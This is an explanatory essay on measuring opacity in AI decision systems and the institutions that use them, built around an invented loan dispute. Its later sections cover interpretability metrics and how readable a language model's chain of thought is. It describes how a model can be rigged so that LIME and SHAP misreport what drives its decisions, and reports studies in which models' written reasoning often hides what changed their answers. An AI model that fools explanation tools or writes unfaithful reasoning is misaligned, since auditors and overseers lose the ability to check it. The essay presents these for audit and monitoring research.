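# Measuring and setting limits on opacity in AI systems and their institutions

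## What opacity is, and to whom a system is opaque

Banks, hospitals and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or a visa. Such a system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how it reached a result. The institution that uses it can also be opaque, whether or not the system is, if it cannot show how it made a decision and who was responsible.

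Technical opacity comes mostly from machine learning. Developers choose a general design and a body of training data, and a learning procedure then sets the internal numbers, or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Developers can normally read these numbers, as Zednik observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). But they often cannot explain how the numbers, which interact in non-linear ways, produce a particular output, which is why such systems are called "black boxes".

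*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives an influential definition of opacity from the philosophy of computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know, at that time, all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements". On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to an agent and a time. A program can be opaque to an engineer in January and clear to her in March, once she has studied it, even if its code has not changed.

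Humphreys leaves open which elements are relevant. Zednik answers that this depends on the person's role. His example is a program that estimates credit risk, and he takes the roles from Tomsett and colleagues (2018). The clerk who types in the data must know the right format for a date of birth. The back-office employee who decides must know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors counted, and a regulator wants to know whether the program has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Only the engineers need to know the program's internal variables. Most of these people would gain little from seeing these variables, because they lack the connection between the output and things in the world, such as incomes and birthplaces. Opacity therefore depends on the system, the audience and the question, so calling a model opaque is incomplete without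 naming the audience and the question.

### The loan case

In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank scores applicants with a model bought from a vendor. It also uses an AI agent, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that can carry out a series of steps by itself. The agent runs on another company's servers. It gathers her documents, the scoring model rates her as too risky, and the agent drafts a refusal letter, which a loan officer approves. Fourteen months later, the woman disputes the decision.

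Part of the industry already worries about disputes like this. When the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, asked for comments on its draft guidance on AI, AEPROSER's *Response to Consultation* suggested a contested credit decision as an additional case study. (AEPROSER is a Spanish association of outsourcing firms.) The people in the dispute need to know quite different things:

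- The applicant needs the factors that counted against her, in terms she can check: which income figure the bank used, which debts, and whether the documents were really hers. She also needs to know how to object.
- The officer, at the moment of approval, needs to know what the score means, where the bank's limit lies, which documents the agent found or failed to find, and whether he is free to overrule the result.
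- The auditor looks across thousands of applications. She needs to know which version of the model ran in which period, how its errors fall on different groups, and how often officers depart from the score.
- The court needs the facts of one refusal: what information went in, which model version and which lending rule applied, who made the decision and with what authority, and whether anyone has altered the records since.

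The vendor's engineers can list every parameter of the scoring model and run it again, so how the score follows from the inputs may be fairly clear to them. But if the judge asks whether the officer weighed the application or merely clicked, the parameters don't help, and the engineers could not answer.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, under which a court reviewing a public body mostly examines how a decision was made rather than whether it was right. The court checks, for example, whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether she handed the decision over entirely to someone else. Private lenders are not subject to these standards, and the paper does not propose that they should be. It borrows the approach and concludes from it that an explanation of the model alone will often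 leave out what a court or regulator needs.

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort applications for temporary visas, and it has an impact assessment and an outside peer review of that algorithm. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), applicants never encounter the system through these documents. They encounter refusals, delays and institutional jargon, and they turn to one another online to work out what happened. The documents helped the department with its reporting far more than they helped the people it refused.

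### Why people cannot find out

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. An organisation may keep its system secret, the audience may lack the technical literacy to read it, or the scale and mathematical complexity of machine learning may defeat even a literate reader, because the computation does not resemble human reasoning. A court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can make up for illiteracy, but neither helps much with the third source. A system can also be opaque for more than one of these reasons. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies and could not get the information, because the system belonged to a third party that held intellectual property in it. Even if the vendor had opened its files, the applicant might not have been able to follow them.

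In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that opacity is less of a technical problem than people suppose. Even with the most inscrutable model, an institution can disclose the characteristics of its training data, the main design choices and the pattern of errors across groups. Institutions often choose to withhold this information, citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg grant that both concerns are sometimes genuine, but note that they are also convenient for a decision-maker with a bad system to hide. They recommend giving different information to different audiences. In the loan case, a judge might read the vendor's design documents while the vendor's competitors do not.

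Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting" opacity, which arises when the people who design, buy and run a system do not think to record the organisational side of it. Perhaps nobody at the bank wrote down why it set its risk limit where it did, or what it told officers about overruling the score. This may be the worst kind of opacity for a dispute that begins 14 months later, since a court can compel the bank to produce a secret record but not one that never existed. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that research that concentrates on explaining models may even encourage the omission by drawing attention away from everything around the model. They recommend selective record-keeping, because a bank that hands over everything it has can hide the relevant page among the rest, on purpose or by accident, which creates another sort of opacity.

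*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" when the affected person does not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out. Müller's example is a bank that tells a refused applicant only that the system has decided. In "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. "Deep" opacity concerns what a body of data might reveal, which no expert can know in advance because a future method or a combination with other data may extract something new. It has little to do with deep neural networks. The bank could not honestly promise the applicant that her transaction history reveals nothing about her health. The refusal letter, however, may be a case of shallow opacity, which Müller treats as a matter of power because the bank could give reasons if it chose. He adds that someone who asks "why?" after a refusal usually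 wants a justification, and a causal account of the computation would not satisfy her.

### Whether opacity comes in degrees

Measuring opacity requires that it come in degrees, but Humphreys's definition looks like a yes-or-no test in which a single unknown element makes a process opaque. Read strictly, that makes almost every process opaque to almost everyone. Humphreys says in a footnote that readers could construct notions of "partially" and "fully" opaque processes, and San Pedro does so in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. Two people can know different amounts about one process, one person can learn more over time, and one process can be harder to follow than another. For some people and processes, opacity cannot be eliminated because the limits of human cognition make some elements permanently unknowable, which Humphreys calls essential opacity. San Pedro leaves open whether anyone can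 measure the degrees, and whether a measurement could be objective.

The obvious measure of opacity, the share of E that X does not know, will not do as it stands because it depends on how finely the process is described, an objection raised in *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021). A climate simulation can be described as one long computation, as a series of states, or as an astronomical number of additions. A scientist may know every element of the coarsest description but hardly any of the finest, though it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. The share could therefore be near zero or near one for the same scientist and the same program.

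Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why it produces its outcomes. He does not think a person's own interests can settle which elements count, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about its details.

The objection is much weaker inside an institution, where the applicant's rights, the auditor's mandate and the rules of evidence settle much of what is relevant, regardless of what anyone cares about. The model version can still matter to the court even if an officer takes no interest in it. Assessors should fix the audience and the question before they count or grade what is missing.

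### Three places where a decision becomes untraceable

It is also useful for an institution to know where traceability is lost. *Tolerance for Opacity* (2026), a paper by AEPROSER president JM García-Maceiras on how much opacity a bank can tolerate, proposes a three-part division. The association submitted the paper with its response.

Model opacity comes from the model's own structure and computation. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) distinguishes "glass-box" models, whose coefficients show an auditor which variables push a score up, from "black-box" models, which even experts struggle to interpret. Public bodies have typically trained their black-box models in house for one task, which let them control the data and development. A general-purpose language model has already been trained by someone else. Schliesser (2026) writes in *On Humphreys opacity,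 Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that neither its users nor its engineers can survey its steps in real time, and he doubts that they always could afterwards.

Process opacity comes from missing logs, versions, data histories or change records, and it gets worse over time. Suppose the bank runs the disputed application again today and the model approves it. The bank may not be able to tell whether the refusal was a mistake or the model has changed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) identifies three ways users can end up unable to explain why the same input now gives a different output. Perhaps nobody kept the information. It may be out of reach, for example in a vendor's archive that the bank has no right to open. Or the bank may have it in a form that the officer cannot use, such as a long technical change log. Some developers retrain their models every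 few weeks or months, and a version may then be obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out.

Responsibility opacity, which García-Maceiras calls "accountability opacity", is difficulty in establishing who decided, approved or can answer for a result. In the loan case, the vendor built the model, another company runs the agent, a committee at the bank presumably set the risk limit, and the officer approved the letter. Each can say that the others are responsible. The bank may hold every relevant document and still have nobody who can explain with authority how they fit together.

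The three places overlap, as García-Maceiras admits. If a vendor retrains a model and discards the old one, the gap in the records also makes it impossible to recover the old model's behaviour. Outsourcing makes it less clear who is responsible and also prevents the bank from seeing the parameters.

The division explains how a simple model can end up more opaque than a complex one. García-Maceiras makes this point conceptually, and two imaginary banks can illustrate it. The first uses an easy-to-follow scorecard that adds up points for eight facts about the applicant. But the bank has changed the points twice without keeping the old table, it stored the applicant's outcome but not the inputs, and several officers approved letters through a shared account. Fourteen months later, nobody can say what happened to this applicant, even though everyone understands the scorecard. The second bank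 uses a large neural network that no one can explain step by step. It kept the exact model file, the input values, the score, the lending rule in force, and the officer's name and note. It can run the application again, get the same score, and change one input at a time to see what would have altered the result.

The second bank is plainly less opaque about this one refusal, but the first may be less opaque about what sort of applicant its model favours in general. The first bank can answer that question from its current table, while the second has to run experiments.

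### Retraceability and its neighbours

The second bank has retraceability, which is the ability to recover, after the fact, the data, model version, steps, rules and responsible people behind one decision. García-Maceiras and others call this "reconstructibility". It does not guarantee a good decision, since a bank may retrace a refusal completely and discover that it was unfair. People often use three other words for retraceability, but each means something different.

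Transparency is the release of information to outsiders. The bank could publish the vendor's documentation, a summary of the training data and the model's error rates, and still be unable to say which payslip the agent gave to the scoring model in this woman's case. It could also retrace her refusal in full before a judge without publishing anything. This is why García-Maceiras says retraceability is compatible with trade secrets, since its audience is supervisors, courts and authorised internal staff.

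Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable, possibly approximate, account of a model's behaviour. Suppose a software tool estimates how much each input influenced the score and finds that low income counted most against the applicant. That explanation may describe the model accurately. But if the agent had taken the income from a payslip for a month of unpaid leave, the refusal would still rest on a misleading figure, and only the stored document would reveal the error.

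Auditability usually means that an inspector can obtain and examine logs and technical traces. For example, a log might show that the agent opened the applicant's file at 10:02, the model returned a score at 10:03 and the officer's account approved the letter at 10:04. An auditor can verify each entry, but the bank still cannot retrace the decision if it cannot find the lending policy that applied that morning or establish who was using the account. The judge may well ask about the minute between score and approval, but the log cannot show whether anyone read the letter.

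## Measuring how hard a predictive model is to follow

The bank's scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and returns one number. Researchers have several ways to measure the opacity of such models. Language models, such as the one behind the bank's agent, need different measures. The available measures capture different aspects of opacity, and they sometimes give conflicting results about which of two models is easier to follow.

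### Working out the output by hand

Simulatability is a person's ability to work out a model's output for a given input without a computer. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who may want to check the calculation behind a client's risk score and find out whether slightly different facts would have changed the score.

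The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried. Each person worked through three models trained on made-up data with two to five inputs: a decision tree (a flow chart of questions), a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability) and a small neural network. Participants first calculated the model's yes-or-no answer, then said what it would be if one input changed slightly. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

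For the tree, 717 people (77%) calculated the output correctly, compared with 592 (64%) for the logistic regression and 556 (60%) for the network. On the changed input, accuracy remained higher for the tree and the regression, but only 499 people (54%) were right about the network, which is statistically no better than guessing. The number who got both answers right was 594 for the tree, 425 for the regression and 337 for the network.

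Slack and colleagues also tested whether an easily computed measure, the number of operations a program performs on one input, could replace the human test. Each branch in a tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a direction. In their example, a path five levels deep took 17 operations and a path ten levels deep took 32. People took longer as the count rose with every type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only with trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. But no participant saw a tree or a regression of that size, so the failures may be due to the type of model rather than the number of operations.

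*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found less difference between simple models of different sizes. In the experiment, 340 people predicted what a neural network would do, with help from either a small decision tree or a list of weights that approximated it. Going from three weights to six, or from a two-level tree to a three-level one, made no significant difference. On data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 79% of the time, compared with 66% for those who could see the weights. On wine-quality data, people who had to work from memory did better with the weights (72%) than with the tree (64%). The study excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the general public would probably do worse.

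### Features, interactions and curves

Nobody will simulate a model made of hundreds of trees by hand, but an auditor may still want to summarise how it behaves. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose three measures that require only running the model, so a bank could apply them to a vendor's model that it cannot open. They split the prediction into parts:

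f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + IA(x)

Here f₀ is the average prediction and each fⱼ(xⱼ) is the separate effect of one feature, such as income. IA(x) is the remainder from interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. The method estimates a separate effect by moving the feature in small steps, using only applicants whose value is already near each step. It averages the change in the prediction at each step and adds up the averages.

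- The number of features used (NF) is the number of features for which swapping in another applicant's value changes at least one prediction.
- Interaction strength (IAS) is the share of the variation in predictions that the separate effects miss. If f_main is the formula above without IA(x), then IAS = Σ(f(x) − f_main(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f₀)². A purely additive model scores 0.
- Main effect complexity (MEC) is the number of parameters needed to draw each feature's effect with straight segments, allowing a small error. A curve with K segments scores MECⱼ = K + (number of segments with a non-zero slope) − 1, so a straight line scores 1. The score for the whole model is ΣVⱼMECⱼ / ΣVⱼ, where Vⱼ is the variance of feature j's effect.

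These measures describe what a model computes and don't account for the form in which it is written, which Molnar and colleagues list as a limitation. On a dataset about superconductors, a random forest (a combination of many trees) used 81 features and had an interaction strength of 0.25. A two-level tree used three features and had almost the same interaction strength, 0.22, though a person could read the whole tree in a few seconds.

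*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) replaces main effect complexity with a count of the features whose effect changes direction, and warns that a model can have low values on every measure and still be complex. In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) derive a single number from how similar different inputs are according to the model. They prove that it generalises older counts, such as the number of splits in a tree or trees in a forest, which would help an auditor compare different kinds of model. The proof does not show whether people find low-scoring models easier to follow.

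### How hard it is to answer questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model's decision. They study models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, and concentrate on three questions. In terms of a loan, these are:

- What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the refusal?
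- What is the smallest set of the applicant's facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are?
- If some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the remaining ones lead to approval?

One kind of model counts as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
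|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting approvals | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the worst-case computing time grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger. Nobody knows a method with that property for the other classes, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP, and #P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems.

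The results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret, since they are not the easiest on any question. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to statements such as "you would have been refused even with a higher income" and again finds trees and linear models easier than networks. Barceló and colleagues also show, under further assumptions, that deeper networks are harder to question than shallow ones.

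These are worst-case results, and a bank's actual model may be much easier to analyze. For example, counting approvals is manageable for a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, as on a points-based scorecard. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive, because most definitions depend on people.

### A tree and a scorecard compared

Suppose the bank fits two models to the same loan data. The decision tree checks the applicant's payment record, then her debts, and checks her income only if the first two results conflict, so it approves anyone with at least two good results out of three. The linear model is a scorecard that gives 3 points for a clean payment record, 2 for low debts, 2 for a high income, and 1 each for two years in the same job, two years at the same address and an existing account. It approves anyone with 6 points or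 more. For simplicity, assume every combination of results is equally common.

| Measure | Tree | Scorecard | Easier to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for one applicant | at most 11 | 18 | tree |
| Features used | 3 | 6 | tree |
| Interaction strength | 0.25 | 0 | scorecard |
| Main effect complexity | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | tie |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | scorecard |
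| Counting approvals | polynomial | #P-complete | tree |

The tree's operation count follows the pattern in Slack and colleagues' example. The scorecard's count is six look-ups, six multiplications, five additions and one comparison with the cutoff. The last three rows describe how each kind of model behaves as it grows, because anyone could question these two small models by hand.

To calculate the interaction strength, we score approval as 1 and refusal as 0, so the tree's average output is 0.5. The best additive approximation starts at 0.5, adds 0.25 for each good answer and subtracts 0.25 for each bad one. For applicants with three, two, one and no good answers, it gives 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, while the tree gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. The approximation is always off by 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625. Dividing that by the output's variance, also 0.25, gives an interaction strength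 of 0.25.

Suppose the woman whose loan the bank refused has a clean record and has spent several years in her job and at her address, but has high debts, a low income and no account. Both the tree and the scorecard refuse her. The scorecard gives her 5 out of a possible 10 points, and she needs 6. On the tree, her debts and income are enough to guarantee the refusal. On the scorecard, the smallest sufficient reason also includes the missing account, because she loses 5 points on the three together and so cannot reach 6. The officer can find this reason by listing the points she lost, largest first. No comparable shortcut is known for large trees.

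An auditor who wants to know how applicants with clean records and high debts generally fare can find out more easily from the tree. Their approval depends only on income, so half the possible combinations lead to approval. She would get the same answer from the scorecard, but she would have to check 16 combinations of the other four facts to find that eight reach the cutoff.

The scores also depend on which output the assessor measures. The tree's rule is equivalent to giving one point for each good answer and approving applicants with at least two. If the assessor measures the total points instead of the final decision, the interaction strength falls from 0.25 to 0, even though every applicant gets the same decision.

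### How well an explanation matches the model

When a model is too complex to read, banks can use a tool that explains it after training. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the complex one. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the features. To find each feature's share, it adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order.

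Fidelity is the degree to which such an explanation matches the model. For a surrogate g and a model f, the usual calculation is the share of N applicants on whom they agree:

fidelity = (number of applicants for whom g(x) = f(x)) / N

An average like this can hide a complete failure on one case. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the bank's model on 9,700 of 10,000 applicants, a fidelity of 97%. All 300 disagreements might fall among the 500 self-employed applicants, which would make the fidelity for that group only 40%. If the woman is self-employed, the surrogate's explanation of her refusal is more likely wrong than right. Even where the surrogate gives the same output as the model, it may have computed it differently.

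SHAP's shares add up to the model's score by construction, so agreement with the score doesn't test the explanation. Instead, researchers often change or remove features in order of their supposed importance and check how much the prediction moves. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the results depend on how one alters the features and that different versions of the test can disagree. Researchers can also use artificial data where they know in advance which features matter. Alonso and Carbo (2022) did this for credit in *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* SHAP was better at finding the relevant features, but its explanations varied considerably with the dataset and the model.

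An accurate explanation can still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. If SHAP were used to explain why the three-question tree refused the woman a loan, it would give +1/6 for her payment record, −1/3 for her debts and −1/3 for her income. These values add up to the difference between the average output of 1/2 and her output of 0. She might conclude that she has to fix both her debts and her income, when fixing either would have got her the loan. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that this happens because LIME and Shapley values give additive explanations that do not separate interactions between features from the features' own effects.

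Baer and colleagues tested how the fidelity of explanations affects people's ability to predict an AI's decisions. They showed 200 participants line charts with highlighted regions that supposedly explained the AI's classifications. The highlighting overlapped with the truly relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and participants' average accuracy was 69%, 63%, 54% and 53% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. With fully correct explanations, many participants still did little better than chance, and of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used.

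People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% correctness, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group as a whole did barely better than guessing. A bank therefore cannot conclude that its explanations are accurate because its customers or officers are satisfied with them.

### Explanations that hide what a model does

A vendor could deliberately build a model that misleads explanation tools. LIME and common versions of SHAP run the model on artificial applicants, made by mixing values from different records. Many of these are implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so the vendor could add a detector that recognises them. The model would then decide by sex for real applicants and by income for artificial ones. Since the explanation tool runs the model mostly on artificial applicants, it would report that income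 drives the decisions. The explanation's measured fidelity could still be high, because the fidelity test uses the same artificial cases.

Dylan Slack and colleagues built models of this kind in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). One of them, trained on German credit data, based its decisions on gender, but LIME and SHAP often attributed those decisions to a harmless feature. The experiment shows that a vendor who controls the model can defeat these tools, but not how often this happens.

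An obvious remedy is to ask only about realistic applicants, but *Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that if a neural network judges which inputs are realistic, questions about even a simple tree or linear model can become as hard as questions about the network. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso recommend Shapley regressions, which test the significance of each variable's contribution. These tests help separate real patterns from noise, but they offer little protection if a vendor has manipulated the SHAP values they start from.

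If the bank kept the exact model and the original inputs, an auditor can check more directly. She can rerun past applications with only the recorded sex changed and see whether the decisions change. She should also compare the outcomes of men and women with similar finances, in case other features stand in for sex.

### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

A bank could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. Researchers disagree about how much less accurate such a model would be.

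The best-known evidence that easier-to-follow models are less accurate in credit scoring is a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), it compared 41 methods and found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. Logistic regression nevertheless remains the standard in regulated retail lending. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes the loss to additive models doing worse when many features interact, but adds that they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

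Those who doubt the trade-off argue that many models often predict about equally well, so a readable one may be among them. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) supports this with data from LendingClub, an American online lender. Interpretable models with 10 features, 88.5% fewer than the benchmark, performed comparably to XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. But the developers needed a black-box model to build these simpler models, because they chose the 10 features by applying SHAP to it.

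One compromise is to keep the complex model but constrain it to behave sensibly, for instance by preventing predicted risk from rising with income. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso tested such constraints on XGBoost with LendingClub data and report that accuracy fell only in the second decimal place. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) adds, in the abstract of the same study, that the constraints had little effect on which variables mattered most. Individual scores changed more than the small average loss in accuracy would suggest. The constraints pulled them towards the average, so safe borrowers looked riskier and risky ones safer, and the scores of some eventual defaulters fell more than those of people who repaid.

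The two sides are partly talking about different things. A constrained XGBoost model is easier to justify to a supervisor, but it may combine hundreds of trees that nobody could work through by hand, so it would fail a test of simulatability that a 10-question scorecard might pass. The two sides also need to agree on what counts as a loss in performance, since a difference in AUC that looks negligible may be expensive across a large loan book.

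A bank cannot rely on general rankings to choose a model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Some methods were reliably better at predicting a quantity, but there was no stable ranking for sorting cases into two classes, such as default and repayment. In these classification tasks, a dataset's characteristics also did not reliably predict which method would perform best. The study did not compare these methods with black-box models, so it did not measure how much accuracy a bank would give up by using an interpretable one. To measure that, the bank has to train both kinds of model on its own applicants.

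## Measuring how much of a language model's reasoning can be read

The agent in the loan case is a language model, and the measures for small predictive models mostly fail on it. A language model reads and writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. It has no fixed list of features whose effects an auditor could separate, because one applicant's file may hold three documents and another's thirty. It also returns text rather than a single number. Nobody could work out its output by hand, because even a small language model with a billion parameters performs roughly a billion multiplications for every token, and Slack and colleagues suspected that people struggle beyond about 100 operations.

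But most current language models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the agent writes "two payslips on file, using the more recent one", an auditor can see where the income figure came from. The text is only useful if it contains the reasoning that led to the answer, so researchers have tried to measure whether it does.

### How far a model can compute without writing

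Most language models are transformers, which pass every token up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows therefore has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit.

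They describe the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An assessor marks the points in the circuit that people can read, usually the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of operations between marked points. Operations that run side by side count once, because depth measures only consecutive steps. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

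depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuit's size must grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Otherwise, a huge lookup table of precomputed answers would make any model appear shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable for a large model, but any circuit that computes the same function as the model gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps (a multiplication and a cutoff function), the second takes 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a cutoff), and the output takes 3 (a multiplication and two rounds of addition), so the depth is at most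 9.

The same method gives bounds of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. The researchers also released a program that does the calculation in seconds, while a person needs hours. Its results are about 28% higher than a person's because it misses some shortcuts.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step. For a standard transformer, they give this approximation:

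depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 26 layers, a d of 1,152 and a maximum S of 32,768, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. The paper's detailed count is 1,954. Doubling the length of the text adds only one step per layer, so a long loan file barely changes the result.

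The choice of what to mark as readable can matter far more than the counting rules. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the draft tokens and lists of numbers that people can't read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's depth twice, once counting these lists as readable and once counting them as unreadable.

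| Model | Basis of the count | Depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by program | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sheffield and colleagues | 1,954 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Engels and colleagues, by program | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | the same, if the passed-on numbers are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | the same, if they are not | 608,016 |

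DiffusionGemma is therefore either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as the Gemma 4 model it was adapted from. It usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would cut the larger figure by about two-thirds. Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure because they could replace the numbers with a few likely tokens at each position without hurting the model's performance. Sheffield and colleagues class the model as deep because its training did not tie those numbers clearly to anything people can understand.

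Their own standard treats tokens as readable if the model learned them from human-understandable material, the developers have not added new symbols for private use, and nobody has altered the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary later training never changes the result, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. This is deliberate, so that a developer can determine the depth before training begins. The drawback is that a model with a garbled chain of thought gets the same score as one that writes clearly.

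A high depth doesn't always mean hidden reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 steps come from repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. Depth also doesn't measure how well a model uses its steps. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. It cites British government tests suggesting that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold.

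Depth is measured in steps, and two models' depths are comparable if the same people count the steps by the same rules. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth. A limit could take the same form, for example "no more than twice the depth of model X". The chief scientist's statement resembles this, but outsiders can't check it because GPT-4's design is not public.

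A limit of this kind would not need to be very precise. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on Sheffield and colleagues' count, and they estimate that the depth of standard designs will double only every three to four years. But a model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps in internal numbers instead of words would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass through its layers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has so far given only qualitative advice, which is that developers should prefer designs that need the chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal". Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to publish evidence about how their designs affect monitorability.

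The bank could ask the company that runs its agent for a depth figure and require the agent to pass only text from one step to the next. This should include the agent's memory, because a memory made of internal numbers adds to the depth each time the agent reads it and writes it back. These measures would not help the applicant much, because depth is more informative about long plans than about a single bad choice. Picking the wrong one of two payslips takes so few steps that even a shallow model could do it without writing anything.

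### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting hints:

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint that favoured another answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had presumably caused the switch.
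4. They checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

The faithfulness rate is how often a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint when the hint has led it to switch its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

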